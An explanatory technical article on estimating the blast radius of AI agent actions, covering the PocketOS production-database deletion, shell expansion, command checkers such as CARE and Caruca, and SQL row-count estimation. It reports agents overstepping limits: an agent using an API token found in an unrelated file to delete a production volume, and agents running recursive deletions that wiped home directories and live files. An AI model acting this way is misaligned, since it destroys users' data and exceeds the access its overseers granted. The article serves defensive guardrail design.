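# Estimating the Blast Radius of an AI Agent's Action Before It Runs

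## What blast radius means and how it can be estimated before a call runs

The blast radius, or reach, of an AI agent's action is everything the action affects, directly or indirectly. In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, such as shell commands, file edits, database writes, emails and requests to a cloud provider, and ordinary software carries them out. Estimating reach before an action runs leaves time to stop the action, narrow it or back up whatever it would change. This is difficult because the text of an action often omits most of what determines its reach, as a deletion at a small software company in April 2026 shows.

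### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, its coding agent was working in staging, a test copy of a system that developers keep separate from production, the system customers use. The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, is the fullest account from the company's side. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. It found an API token, a string that authenticates requests to a provider's programming interface, in a file unrelated to its task.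 It used the token to send a single `volumeDelete` request, whose only argument was a volume identifier. The volume held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the same request and agrees that the agent found a long-lived token on disk. The two accounts differ on permissions and backups.

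Crane wrote that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove custom domains, and that at Railway "every token is effectively root", meaning unrestricted. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project or environment, plus a separate login scheme for third-party apps. The PocketOS token had account scope, the widest, and he concedes that the creation flow did not make the choice of scope obvious. Both men can be partly right, because narrower tokens existed, but as he describes them, they limit access by workspace, project or environment, and none would have allowed domain changes while blocking volume deletion.

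Crane wrote that Railway kept backups in the same volume, so they were lost with it and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion cascaded and made the backups "look unavailable" in the interface, but Railway kept separate offsite copies in case of disaster. The company's documentation at the time favours Crane's account, since Railway's *Backups* states that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

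Railway restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane had complained in a post of going more than 30 hours without an answer about recovery. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*).

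Anyone reading the request beforehand would have seen a function name and a string of letters and digits. Three things were missing:

1. **Which environment the identifier belonged to.** A production volume and a staging volume have identifiers that look alike. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, the model produced text in which it had "guessed" that the deletion would stay within staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what led to the call, but the request would have looked the same whatever the cause.
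2. **What the token allowed.** Its owner thought it managed domains.
3. **What else the deletion removed.** The rule about backups stood on a documentation page and nowhere in the request.

The opaque identifier can mislead people too. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer with two volumes mounted at the same path tried to delete the spare with the same `volumeDelete` call and deleted the production data instead. The customer's post, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), does not mention an agent.

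### Calls, effects and affected sets

A tool call is a structured request by an AI agent to run a named function with given arguments. In the reference design in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, the model interacts with the outside world only through these calls, in a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating state. A direct effect is a change to an item that the call names or selects. A downstream effect is a change that something else makes in response. The affected set contains every item the action changes or contacts.

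For PocketOS, the direct effect was the loss of one volume. Railway's server then removed the backups, or at least hid them. The booking software lost its records, so the next morning rental businesses could not identify the customers at their counters. Crane spent that day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. An affected set therefore needs a stated boundary, because it could cover only the volume and its backups at Railway or extend to drivers who had never heard of either company. Downstream effects can also remain after the direct effect is repaired. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a software release that stays public after the agent's owner reverts the local file behind it.

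*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) represents the effect of a tool call as a random draw, e ~ E(a), where a is the command and e is the resulting change to files, databases or physical equipment. As written, this distribution depends only on the command. A usable estimate also has to account for the target's state, since the same deletion matters little when the volume is an empty test disk.

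"Blast radius" has at least two meanings in the literature. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as what one mistake or compromise can reach before the system requires a new authorization decision. This depends on the agent and its credentials, so it is the same whichever call comes next. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a layer that authorizes agents' actions, defines it as an upper bound on the possible side effects of a single action. Only the per-action definition can distinguish a harmless call from a ruinous one made with the same credentials.

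### Reach, severity, likelihood and reversibility

Reach is how far an action's effects extend, and severity is how bad they are. An action can have wide reach but little severity, such as correcting the capitalisation of a million names. Deleting the only copy of an encryption key affects one item but may ruin a company. Likelihood is the chance that an effect happens at all.

Reversibility is whether someone can undo the effect. After the incident, Railway made volume deletions through the API wait 48 hours before becoming final, as deletions through the dashboard already did, according to its *Changelog #0288*. The same request still targets the same volume, but a mistake can now be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, argue that permission to call a tool does not establish whether a mistake can be undone. In their experiments with files, Git, databases and browsers,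 recovery depended on what state someone had captured beforehand, on later changes and on the recovery route. They also compared tools' existing labels with their own draft ratings of reversibility, and the two disagreed on 118 of 481 tools. Because the ratings are drafts, either set could be wrong where they differ, but a program that trusts either will sometimes misjudge whether an action can be undone.

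Many systems merge some of these quantities. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent may act without a check, computes risk as r = p × c, where p is a calibrated probability and c is the consequence. The consequence is a fixed severity for the tool multiplied by a scope factor, which grows with the number of records or the amount of money. *CASEL* handles reversibility mostly outside this formula, using it to determine which options are available, such as running the call in a sandbox or asking for approval, but the scope factor also includes rollback cost. *Bounded Agents* (2026) goes further and adds scope, irreversibility and data sensitivity into one score, so a wide but recoverable change can score the same as a narrow and permanent one.

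### Five sources of an estimate

Static analysis works out what a call will do by reading its text, using some knowledge of what each function does. It takes almost no time or computation. For the PocketOS request, it would have returned "destructive, one volume, hosted at Railway", which would have justified a pause. With the provider's documentation, a static analyser could add that deleting the volume also deletes its backups, but not how many backups there were.

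A state query is a read-only question to the target system that supplies information missing from the text. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* documents three queries that would have helped PocketOS. One lists a project's volumes, another returns the details of a volume instance, which the page defines as a volume in a specific environment, and the third lists that instance's backups. State queries require read access, a round trip for each question, and a designer who knows which questions to ask. The estimator also needs the documentation's rule that deleting a volume deletes its backups, because listing the backups does not reveal this.

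In a dry run, the target system reports what a call would do without executing it. Dry runs take the caller little effort, but the provider has to build them, and each covers only the effects its builders chose to simulate. Railway's page on volumes lists no preview of a deletion. Railway's dashboard has something close to a preview, a diff of the collected changes to a project that it shows before they take effect, but the agent bypassed the dashboard by sending its request straight to the API.

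Staged execution runs the call on a copy, or in a layer that can be rolled back, and measures the result before committing it. It can catch undocumented effects, which the other methods cannot, but it needs the most storage and computing time and adds the most delay. A copy that lacks the real system's backups or subscribers will also show no effect on them. *CASEL* permits its sandbox only where the change is reversible or a dry-run interface exists, never for irreversible commitments. A sent email cannot be rolled back, so staging can at most hold an email in a queue. *Cordon* (2026), which adds a transaction boundary around an agent's whole task, describes a trade-off between acting early enough to block an effect before it does damage and waiting to observe more of what the agent actually did, when it may be too late to prevent it.

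The remaining source is the credential's permissions, which set an upper bound on what any call could do. Finding that bound requires an inventory of credentials and an evaluation of every policy that applies to them, after which one calculation covers every call. For the PocketOS token, the bound was everything in the account, across all its workspaces. This was correct, but the same bound applied to the domain changes for which PocketOS had made the token, so a warning based on it alone would have fired on those changes too.

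A bound can also be too low if the inventory is incomplete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* counts filesystem permissions, network routes and services that will act on an agent's behalf among the agent's effective capabilities. That token shows why. Nobody had issued it to the agent for its staging task, but permission to read one file gave the agent the ability to delete production.

### Reach as a set of nodes in a graph

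A dependency graph shows both direct and downstream effects. Each node is a resource, and an arrow from u to v means that a change to u can change v. The reach of a change to node v is the set R(v), which contains v and every node that can be reached from v by following arrows. To compute it, a program starts with v, adds every node at the end of an arrow leaving the set, and repeats until it finds no new nodes. The running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows, so even a large graph takes little time.

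A simplified version of the PocketOS case has five nodes: the volume, its backups, the database, the booking application and the web domain. Four arrows connect them: volume → backups, volume → database, database → booking application, and domain → booking application.

| Node that the call changes | Nodes it reaches | Size of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | volume, backups, database, booking application | 4 |
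| Database | database, booking application | 2 |
| Domain | domain, booking application | 2 |
| Backups | backups | 1 |

The estimate is only as accurate as the graph's arrows. An engineer who had never read the line about wiping a volume would leave out volume → backups, and the computed reach would fall from four nodes to three with no sign that anything was missing. Extra arrows make the reach too large. If the booking application could run for a day on cached data, a brief database outage would not affect it, but the graph would still include it because an arrow records only that an effect can happen.

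*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) refines the idea for GuardedAct, a system that repairs failing web services. GuardedAct follows the graph for at most three hops from the target service and computes B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a), where w(s) is the share of traffic that service s carries and p(s | a) is the estimated probability that action a degrades it. The three-hop limit is based on a pilot study in which effects further out contributed less than 2% of total degradation. This approach is reasonable for slow or failing services, which the formula was built to predict, but it would work badly for deletions. A backup store receives almost no requests until someone needs it, so a weight based on traffic would put the loss of every backup close to zero.

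### Overestimates and underestimates

An underestimate lets a damaging call through as routine, as in the PocketOS case. The mistake behind that case is not rare. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, against a production database. An overestimate delays a harmless call and takes a few seconds of someone's attention. The q-error, the usual measure of error for count estimates, doesn't distinguish between the two. Predicting 10 rows when there are 100 gets the same score as predicting 100 when there are 10.

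An estimator that always errs high will raise repeated false alarms, which can make the person answering them less attentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and takes this as a sign that review can become habitual. It also says that most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone does not prove inattention.

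Some invented figures show how much inattention would matter. Suppose a check takes one minute and an unreviewed wrong deletion loses forty hours, or 2,400 minutes. If the reviewer catches every error, a check saves time on average once the chance of a wrong deletion passes 1 in 2,400. If the reviewer has stopped reading closely and catches only one error in ten, the break-even point rises to 1 in 240, and calls with risks in between are no longer worth checking. A single high estimate wastes little time, but habitually estimating high uses up the attention reviewers need to catch another incident like PocketOS.

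### Estimates that go out of date

Every estimate describes the target at the moment of checking, but the target can change before the call runs. Security researchers call this flaw time-of-check to time-of-use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for language-model agents as a case where the agent reads some state, an attacker or an ordinary process changes that state, and the agent then acts as if it were unchanged. The paper's benchmark leaves out tasks with a single call because the flaw needs a check followed by a use. Estimating the blast radius of a single call adds a check, so the flaw can occur there too. For example, a query may count 40 matching rows, but by the time someone approves the deletion, it may match 4,000.

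*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that combining rewritten prompts, state monitoring and "tool fusing", which joins the check and the use into one operation, reduced such flaws from 12% of the agents' runs to 8%. The benchmark's tasks were chosen because a later call relies on an earlier reading, so ordinary work may show a lower rate. A stricter remedy is to repeat the count inside the same database transaction as the deletion and abort if it differs from the number the approver saw. This works only if the transaction also blocks other writers between the count and the deletion.

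The target system's rules can change as well as its contents. At the time of the PocketOS incident, `volumeDelete` took effect immediately. Within days Railway had added the 48-hour delay, which made any estimator with the old behaviour written into it wrong. In this case the error was harmless, because the estimator would overstate the damage.

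## Shell commands: which files and processes will be affected

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, the program that reads a line of text and starts other programs. It is usually easier to see what a shell command will affect than it was with the PocketOS request, because the command names a program, options and paths. But the paths are often patterns or variables, which the shell replaces with actual file names only when it runs the line. To predict which files a command will affect, an estimator has to make the same replacements without starting the program.

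### Five steps from a line of text to a list of files

| Step | What it establishes | What it needs from the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parse the line into simple commands | Which programs run, in what order | Very little: any aliases and shell functions the user has defined |
| 2. Expand variables, wildcards and substitutions | The exact arguments each program receives | Variable values, the home directory, directory listings, the output of embedded commands |
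| 3. Look up what each program does with its flags | Whether it reads, changes or deletes its arguments | Which program and version the name refers to |
| 4. Resolve paths and links | Which files the arguments refer to | The current directory and the links on disk |
| 5. List and count the files | The affected set and its size | Directory contents and permissions |

A simple command is one program with its arguments, plus any variable assignments and redirections of its input or output. The line `cd build; rm -rf *` contains two simple commands. If the folder `build` does not exist, `cd` fails and `rm` deletes the contents of whatever directory the shell was in. If `&&` replaced the semicolon, `rm` would run only if `cd` succeeded. Parsing also finds effects caused by the shell itself. For example, given `> results.txt`, the shell empties any existing file of that name before it starts the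 program on the left.

Most of the difficulty lies in expansion. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) describes how it works under POSIX, the standard that Unix shells broadly follow. The shell replaces `~` with the path of the home directory, variables with their values, embedded commands with their output, and arithmetic with its result. It then splits unquoted results into separate arguments, replaces wildcard patterns with the names of matching files, and removes the quotation marks. In one of the paper's examples, the variable `x` holds the text `a b`. The command `ls $x` lists two files, `a` and `b`, while `ls "$x"` looks for one file called `a b` and finds nothing. With `rm` in place of `ls`, the unquoted command would delete both files and the quoted one would delete neither.

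An agent can misjudge which files a command will affect even when it has identified the right target. A Japanese news report, @IT's *AIが「ホームディレクトリ全削除」 重要データ消失で相次ぐ悲劇*, relays a November 2025 case that Docker, which offers a sandbox for agents, had collected. Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to delete it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell expanded the unquoted `~` to the path of the developer's home directory before running `rm`, so `rm` deleted the home directory.

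Greenberg and Blatt developed Smoosh, a formal definition of the shell's behaviour that also runs as a working shell. They compared it with seven existing shells on three test suites, and it followed the standard most closely. Its most useful feature for predicting reach is a symbolic mode that simulates requests to the operating system instead of making them, so a user can step through an expansion and see how the arguments are formed. Smoosh models the shell but not the programs the shell starts, so it covers only the first two steps. It also has to pick one interpretation where the standard allows several, and Greenberg and Blatt count 70 uses of the word "unspecified" in the parts of the standard about the shell. A checker can therefore interpret a command differently from the shell that runs it, and approve the command based on a wrong prediction of its effects.

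### A recursive delete with an empty variable

The command `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes everything inside the directory whose path is in the variable `DIR`. Suppose `DIR` is `/home/ana/app/build`, which contains a `lib` folder with 200 files, a `cache` folder with 40 files, and `index.html`. The table compares this with the case where the variable is empty.

| Step | `DIR` is `/home/ana/app/build` | `DIR` is empty |
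|---|---|---|
| Parse | `rm` with the flags `-rf` and one pattern | The same |
| Expand the variable | `/home/ana/app/build/*` | `/*` |
| Expand the wildcard | Three paths: `cache`, `index.html` and `lib` inside `build` | Every visible entry at the top of the file system, including `/etc`, `/home` and `/usr` |
| Look up the program | Deletes each path and everything beneath it, without asking | The same |
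| Resolve links | None of the three is a link | Some entries may be links, and `rm` removes the link and leaves its target |
| Count | 241 files and 2 folders | Every file beneath those entries that the account has permission to delete |

The quotation marks around `$DIR` make no difference here. They stop the shell from splitting the value into several arguments, but an empty value stays empty. GNU `rm`, the version on most Linux systems, refuses to delete `/` recursively, but this safeguard does not apply because the shell has already expanded the path to `/etc`, `/home` and so on before `rm` starts. Writing `"${DIR:?}"/*` instead makes the shell stop with an error when `DIR` is empty or missing. Greenberg and Blatt include this form of variable reference in their definition.

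Mistakes of this kind have destroyed data. In a well-known incident that The Register reported in January 2015, a script for Steam, the computer-games service, wiped users' hard drives. Greenberg and Blatt attribute this to a misunderstanding of expansion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a similar accident with an agent, which the developer, Sebastien Guillemot, described in August 2026. Claude was testing a script that was supposed to delete only temporary files. The test stored the home directory's path in a variable, and its clean-up step used the same variable name, so the clean-up ran on the home directory.

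The command's text alone does not distinguish the table's two columns until the second step. Reading the variable once is enough to distinguish them, and this takes about as little work as a state query can. But the estimator has to read the value from the shell that will run the command. If the agent's tool starts a fresh shell for every call, a value the agent assigned in one call no longer exists in the next, and an estimator that uses the old value will predict 241 files for a command that will delete far more.

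### What each program does with its arguments

Once the estimator has the exact arguments, it must determine what the program will do with them. Plain `rm` deletes a file, and fails if the path is a directory or doesn't exist. With `-r` it also deletes a directory and everything inside, and with `-f` it ignores a missing path. An analyser can record each combination of flags as a precondition and a postcondition. For `rm -r`, the precondition is that the path exists, and the postcondition is that it no longer does.

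Shseer, a static analyser for shell scripts, uses such conditions to find scripts that might delete a system directory by accident. It analyses scripts symbolically, so it can work out what each command could do to the file system, given what the script has established so far, without knowing the value of a variable such as `DIR`. It can therefore warn about `"$DIR"/*` without access to the machine, which is useful when someone reviews a script that will run elsewhere. The warning only shows that a disastrous deletion is possible. To count the files a command would affect on a particular machine at a particular time, the estimator still has to inspect that machine.

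Analysers of this type are rare. *ShellFuzzer* (2024), a paper on testing shells, lists only a few research projects on the rigorous analysis of shell scripts. One of them, ABash, found bugs in open-source scripts but is not guaranteed to find every effect or to avoid reporting false ones. One obstacle is that people have had to write the conditions for each command and combination of flags by hand.

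*Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek et al., 2025) automates that work by observing what commands do. It gives a command's manual page to a language model, GPT-4o, which returns a structured list of the command's flags and argument types. Caruca then generates valid command lines and pairs each with different states of the file system, in which a path may be missing, a file, an empty directory or a non-empty directory. For `rm`, it generates 8,749,056 pairs. Caruca runs every pair in a disposable layer over the real disk and records the system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open, write or delete a file. After each run, it compares the files with their original state. The stages after the manual page is processed don't use the language model.

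This process runs once per command, long before any agent uses the command. Lamprou and colleagues measured or projected its running time at under an hour for 103 of 120 commands when they allowed at most two flags per command line. That limit covers 99.6% of the command lines they collected from public scripts.

Caruca's specifications were correct for 59 of the 60 commands that already had hand-written ones. The exception was `git`, whose behaviour depends on the internal state of a repository. The language model's lists of flags and arguments were perfect for 116 of 120 commands. The 59-of-60 result is limited evidence that Caruca can predict deletions, because 69 of the hand-written specifications came from two systems that speed up scripts. Those specifications record matters such as whether a command can process its input in parallel. The 18 that came from Shseer do describe effects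 on files, and Caruca matched all of them. With Caruca's specifications, Shseer also found the bug in each of 12 test scripts, though Shseer's developers had written those scripts.

Lamprou and colleagues report that Caruca's exploration covers 97.78% of the 666,468 command invocations they gathered from scripts on GitHub, but most of that coverage depends on treating different arguments as equivalent. Caruca had run only 10% of the invocations in exactly the same form. The share rises to 18% if paths of the same type are treated as equivalent, and likewise integers, and to 94% if all text arguments are too. As they acknowledge, that last assumption fails for a command like `xargs`, which runs whatever command its arguments specify. When they made the assumption only for commands that print or filter text, such as `echo` and `grep`, 236,048 invocations matched, or about 35%. The assumption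 matters less for `rm` or `mv`, whose arguments are paths, so coverage of the commands that most often delete files may be higher than 35%, but they give no separate figure for those commands.

### Links and counts

Caruca's model of the file system leaves out symbolic links, which point to a file or folder elsewhere. These links can make a command delete more than it appears to. If `shortcut` is a link to a folder, `rm -r shortcut` removes only the link. With `rm -r shortcut/*`, the shell follows the link and passes the contents of the real folder to `rm`, which deletes them.

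A developer described such a loss in September 2026, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The account is unverified and comes only from that developer. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. One of the copies contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, and these led back to the live project. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* adds that the agent had written a clean-up script with a check for links, but the check missed nested directories. The script removed about 55,550 files in 103 seconds instead of the intended 7,332, including 48,218 live files. It also deleted the database where Git, the version-control program, kept the project's history, so Git could list the missing files but not restore them.

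The predicted 7,332 was too low by a factor of about 7.6. Counting beforehand would have exposed the error only if the count had followed the junctions as the deletion did. A count that used the script's own faulty check would have returned the expected number and made the deletion look safe.

The simplest way to keep a count and a deletion consistent is to have the same program do both. `find` is a standard tool that walks through a directory, tests each entry and performs an action on those that pass. This command deletes log files that nobody has modified for more than 30 days:

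```
find /srv/app/logs -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete
```

To count them, the estimator puts a harmless action in place of `-delete`:

```
find /srv/app/logs -depth -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -printf x | wc -c
```

The modified `find` command prints one letter for each match instead of deleting it, and `wc -c` counts the letters. Printing file names and counting lines could overcount, because a file name can contain a line break. The added `-depth` makes `find` visit a folder's contents before the folder itself, as `-delete` does automatically. The print action must be in the same position as the original `-delete`, because `find` evaluates its conditions from left to right. If `-delete` comes before `-name`, the command deletes every file whatever its name or age, and a count in the same position will include them all.

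The number of matches can still differ from the number of files affected. The command `find . -name node_modules -exec rm -rf {} +` removes folders of downloaded JavaScript packages, and a single matching folder may contain tens of thousands of files, so the estimator also has to list each folder's contents. The same applies to the three paths in the worked example, where an empty `DIR` would require the estimator to walk the entire disk. An estimator can avoid the wait by stopping at a limit, say 10,000 files, because a reviewer who sees "more than 10,000" already knows enough to refuse.

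### Processes and containers

Commands that stop running programs also select their targets by pattern. `pkill python` sends a termination signal to every process whose name contains "python". With the `-f` flag, `pkill` matches the pattern against the whole command line that started each process, so `pkill -f report` could stop both a nightly reporting job and a text editor that someone opened with `report.txt`. `pgrep` uses the same matching rules but only lists the matches. On Linux, `pgrep -a -f report` prints the command line of each process that `pkill -f report` would directly affect, along with any that the account has no permission to stop. The list may also wrongly include the shell that runs the check, if that shell's own command line contains "report".

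Processes come and go much faster than files, so the list soon goes out of date. Stopping the listed processes by ID immediately after the check is safer than running the pattern again, which may match new ones. By default, `pkill` sends a signal that requests termination, which gives a program the chance to save its work, whereas `pkill -9` ends it at once. The process list does not include downstream effects. For example, stopping a database server disconnects every program using it, and a service manager may restart the server seconds later.

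Containers are programs that run in isolation, each with its own file system. The command `docker stop $(docker ps -q)` stops every running container on a machine, because the embedded `docker ps -q` returns all their identifiers. An estimator cannot know the output of an embedded command without running it, but this one only reads, so the estimator can safely run it in advance to list the affected containers. Stopping them can also destroy data, because Docker deletes any container started with `--rm` as soon as it stops, along with any unnamed storage volumes attached to it. The estimator can check for this setting with one more query, `docker inspect`.

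### CARE: scoring danger without counting files

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, present a checker that goes through parts of the first four steps and leaves out the last. CARE examines each command that an agent is about to run and decides whether to allow it, warn about it or deny it. It begins by rewriting the command into a standard form without executing anything. Four layers then each assign a score between 0 and 1, and a fifth combines the scores:

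- The structural layer parses the command and scores constructs such as embedded commands.
- The semantic layer places the program in a risk class and adjusts for its flags. Reading files scores 0, fetching from a network 0.40 and destroying data 1.
- The path layer considers where the command acts. Reading a file in the system directory `/etc` scores 0.10, and writing there scores 0.70.
- The pattern layer compares the command with 139 rules, 123 of which come from public catalogues of attack techniques.

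The combined score is

score = 0.3 × semantic + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structural.

CARE allows commands that score below 0.15, denies those that score 0.35 or above, and warns about those in between. In one of the paper's examples, `rsync` copies a build folder to another machine. The command scores 0.40 on the semantic layer, 0.75 on the pattern layer and 0 on the other two. The weighted total is 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial. The full version of CARE refers the less clear-cut warnings to a language model, which allowed this command. The static version blocks every command that receives a warning.

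Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. The static version took an average of 0.34 milliseconds per command. It blocked 75.91% of the dangerous commands (its recall), missing 53, and wrongly blocked 1.82% of the safe ones. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of blocked commands that were dangerous, was 84.99%. Adding the language model raised this to 85.64% by allowing three harmless commands that the static version had blocked, but the difference was not statistically significant.

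They also removed one layer at a time from the static version:

| Version | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 75.91% | 84.99% |
| Without the semantic layer | 42.27% | 58.31% |
| Without the path layer | 52.73% | 68.04% |
| Without the pattern layer | 60.91% | 75.49% |
| Without the structural layer | 73.18% | 83.20% |

Removing the layers for what a program does (semantics) and where it acts (paths) causes the two largest drops in F1, 26.68 and 16.95 points. Some of the loss may be an artefact of the formula, because removing a layer lowers a command's score by up to 0.3, and more commands will pass unless the thresholds are lowered too. But the pattern layer has the same weight as the other two, and removing it lowers F1 by less, which suggests that semantics and paths carry more of the information.

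Dangerous commands made up 40% of this test but are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues work through a case in which 1% of 10,000 commands are dangerous. The static version would catch about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands and block about 180 harmless ones, so roughly seven in ten of its blocks would be false alarms. The version with the language model would halve the false alarms, but it did worse than the static version on 600 commands that the same model had written in response to malicious instructions. Without any checker, 74.83% of those commands ran successfully in a test container. The static version reduced this to 37.33%, and the version with the language model reduced it to 52.50%.

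These results all concern danger, and CARE does not predict which files or processes a command will affect. Its path score comes from the most sensitive path in the command, so adding a thousand paths that are no more sensitive would not change it. Any path in the agent's workspace scores 0, whether the command reads or writes there. CARE resolves links in the paths that a command names, but this would not find the 614 junctions in the developer's account, because they were inside the folder. Liu and colleagues also do not list the shell's variables among the information available to CARE. If `DIR` was set in an earlier call, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` would get the same score whether it would delete 241 files or a whole disk. Because CARE is fast, it is better suited to choosing which commands need a slower count of what they would affect.

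### Scripts, build tools and package installers

All five steps depend on the command line showing what will happen once the estimator has filled in the machine's state. Many commands that agents run every day don't show this. `make clean` usually deletes a software project's temporary files, but what it deletes depends on instructions in a separate file, the Makefile. A specification of `make` can record only that it carries out those instructions. The estimator can open the Makefile and apply the five steps to each command in it, or use `make`'s built-in preview flag, but those commands may start other scripts.

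A command such as `python cleanup.py` is even harder to predict because it runs a program written in a general-purpose language. The program may build its paths from today's date, a configuration file or a reply from a server. No method can determine which files every possible program will delete, for the same reason that no method can determine whether every program will eventually stop. In practice, many short scripts are easy to analyse, and if the agent has just written the script, the checker at least has its full text. The clean-up that removed 48,218 live files used a script of this sort. Reading it would have revealed a recursive deletion, but not where the junctions led.

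Package installers such as `npm install` and `pip install` download software written by strangers, which may not be on the machine yet and can include code that runs during installation. Liu and colleagues labelled `pip install -r requirements.txt` safe in their test. That label is reasonable for a typical project, but the command doesn't contain the package names or the code inside the packages. Analysis can go further when the installation scripts are written in shell. According to *ShellFuzzer*, researchers used CoLiS, a formally verified interpreter for a core shell language, to find many bugs in the scripts that accompany packages for Debian, a version of Linux.

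For the remaining cases, an estimator should report that the affected set is unknown, because a count of the files named in the command would be far too low. It can still give an upper bound for files, which is every file the account can write to. A more precise answer requires running the command where its changes can be discarded, as in Caruca's disposable layer or YoloFS, a file system designed for agents. This measures changes to files, but discarding them can't undo anything the installer has sent over the network.

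## SQL writes: how many rows will change

A shell command usually names its files or gives a pattern that matches them. A write to a relational database, which stores data in tables of rows and columns, names a table and describes the rows to change. An agent might send this statement in SQL, the language of such databases:

```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE city = 'Paris' AND country = 'France';
```

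Parsing a `DELETE` or `UPDATE` statement shows the operation, the table and the filter, which is the condition after `WHERE`. For an `UPDATE`, it also shows which columns will change and their new values. Parsing doesn't show how many rows match the filter, because that depends on the data, so a `DELETE` could remove no rows or every row in the table.

A `DELETE` or `UPDATE` with no `WHERE` clause applies to every row, and a checker can detect this from the statement's text alone, without connecting to the database. PlanetScale, a database host, offers agents a server built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools. Coutermarsh's *Introducing the PlanetScale MCP server* says the server blocks both kinds of statement when they lack a `WHERE` clause. A filter such as `id > 0` passes this check but usually matches every row.

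### The planner's estimate

Before a database runs a statement, its planner chooses a method, such as reading the whole table or using an index. The best choice depends on how many rows each step will produce, so the planner estimates those numbers. This is called cardinality estimation. Putting `EXPLAIN` before a statement shows the plan and the estimates without running the statement. This is fast even on a huge table because the planner works mostly from stored statistics.

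*Statistics Used by the Planner* describes the statistics that the query planner in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, uses to estimate how many rows match a condition. They include the approximate number of rows in each table and a list of the most common values in each column. The `ANALYZE` command collects the column statistics from a random sample of rows. The planner uses these statistics to calculate the condition's selectivity, the fraction of rows that satisfy it, and multiplies this by the number of rows in the table.

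When a filter has two conditions, the planner normally multiplies their selectivities, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. Suppose the `customers` table has 1,000,000 rows, of which 2% have the city Paris and 5% have the country France, and every Paris customer is in France.

- Planner's prediction: 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1,000 rows
- Rows that match: 1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 rows
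- q-error: 20,000 / 1,000 = 20

The planner's estimate would be right only if 5% of the Paris customers were in France. Running `ANALYZE` again would not help, because both percentages are already right. PostgreSQL's documentation has a similar example from a table of US postcodes. Washington, DC makes up about 0.35% of the sampled rows, but multiplying the separate frequencies of the city and the state gives 0.0027%, more than 100 times too low.

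An administrator can correct this by using `CREATE STATISTICS` to have PostgreSQL measure how strongly chosen columns depend on each other. The planner would then ignore the redundant condition on `country` and predict about 20,000 rows. The administrator has to choose the columns in advance because there are too many combinations to measure them all. The correction for dependent columns applies only to simple equality conditions and lists of values, not to date ranges or text searches. It can also cause overestimates. If a statement's conditions are San Francisco and the postcode 90210, which belongs to another city, the planner treats them as compatible and predicts some matching rows, although there are none.

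Sampling whole rows at random avoids the independence assumption. In a sample of 1,000 customers from a table of one million, about 20 would be in Paris, and all of them would also be in France, so the estimate for the full table is roughly 20,000. That estimate would typically be off by about 4,400 rows in either direction, which is still far better than being off by a factor of 20. Sampling fails when matches are rare, because if a filter selects only ten rows in a million, the sample will probably contain none of them.

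A program that reads `EXPLAIN` output also has to take the row estimate from the right line. In recent versions of PostgreSQL, the top line of the plan for an ordinary `DELETE` or `UPDATE` shows `rows=0` because that step returns no rows to the user. The estimate of how many rows will change is on the next line, for the step that finds them. A checker that reads only the top line will predict zero changed rows for every such statement.

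### Joins make the estimate worse

A write can select rows by matching them with rows in other tables, for example to delete all orders placed by customers in Paris. This matching is called a join. In *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015), Leis, Gubichev and colleagues measured how joins affect the estimates of five database systems. They loaded each system with data from the Internet Movie Database, wrote 113 queries with 3 to 16 joins each, and compared the estimated size of every intermediate result with its true size.

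For filters on a single table, the median q-error was close to 1 in all five systems, so most estimates were nearly perfect. The worst were very bad. In PostgreSQL, 5% of the estimates had a q-error of about 6 or more, and the largest was 207. One commercial system had a q-error above 5,000 at the same percentile. Errors then grew quickly with each join:

| Joins | PostgreSQL estimates wrong by 10 times or more | Same figure for the most accurate system |
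|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 25% |
| 3 | 52% | 36% |

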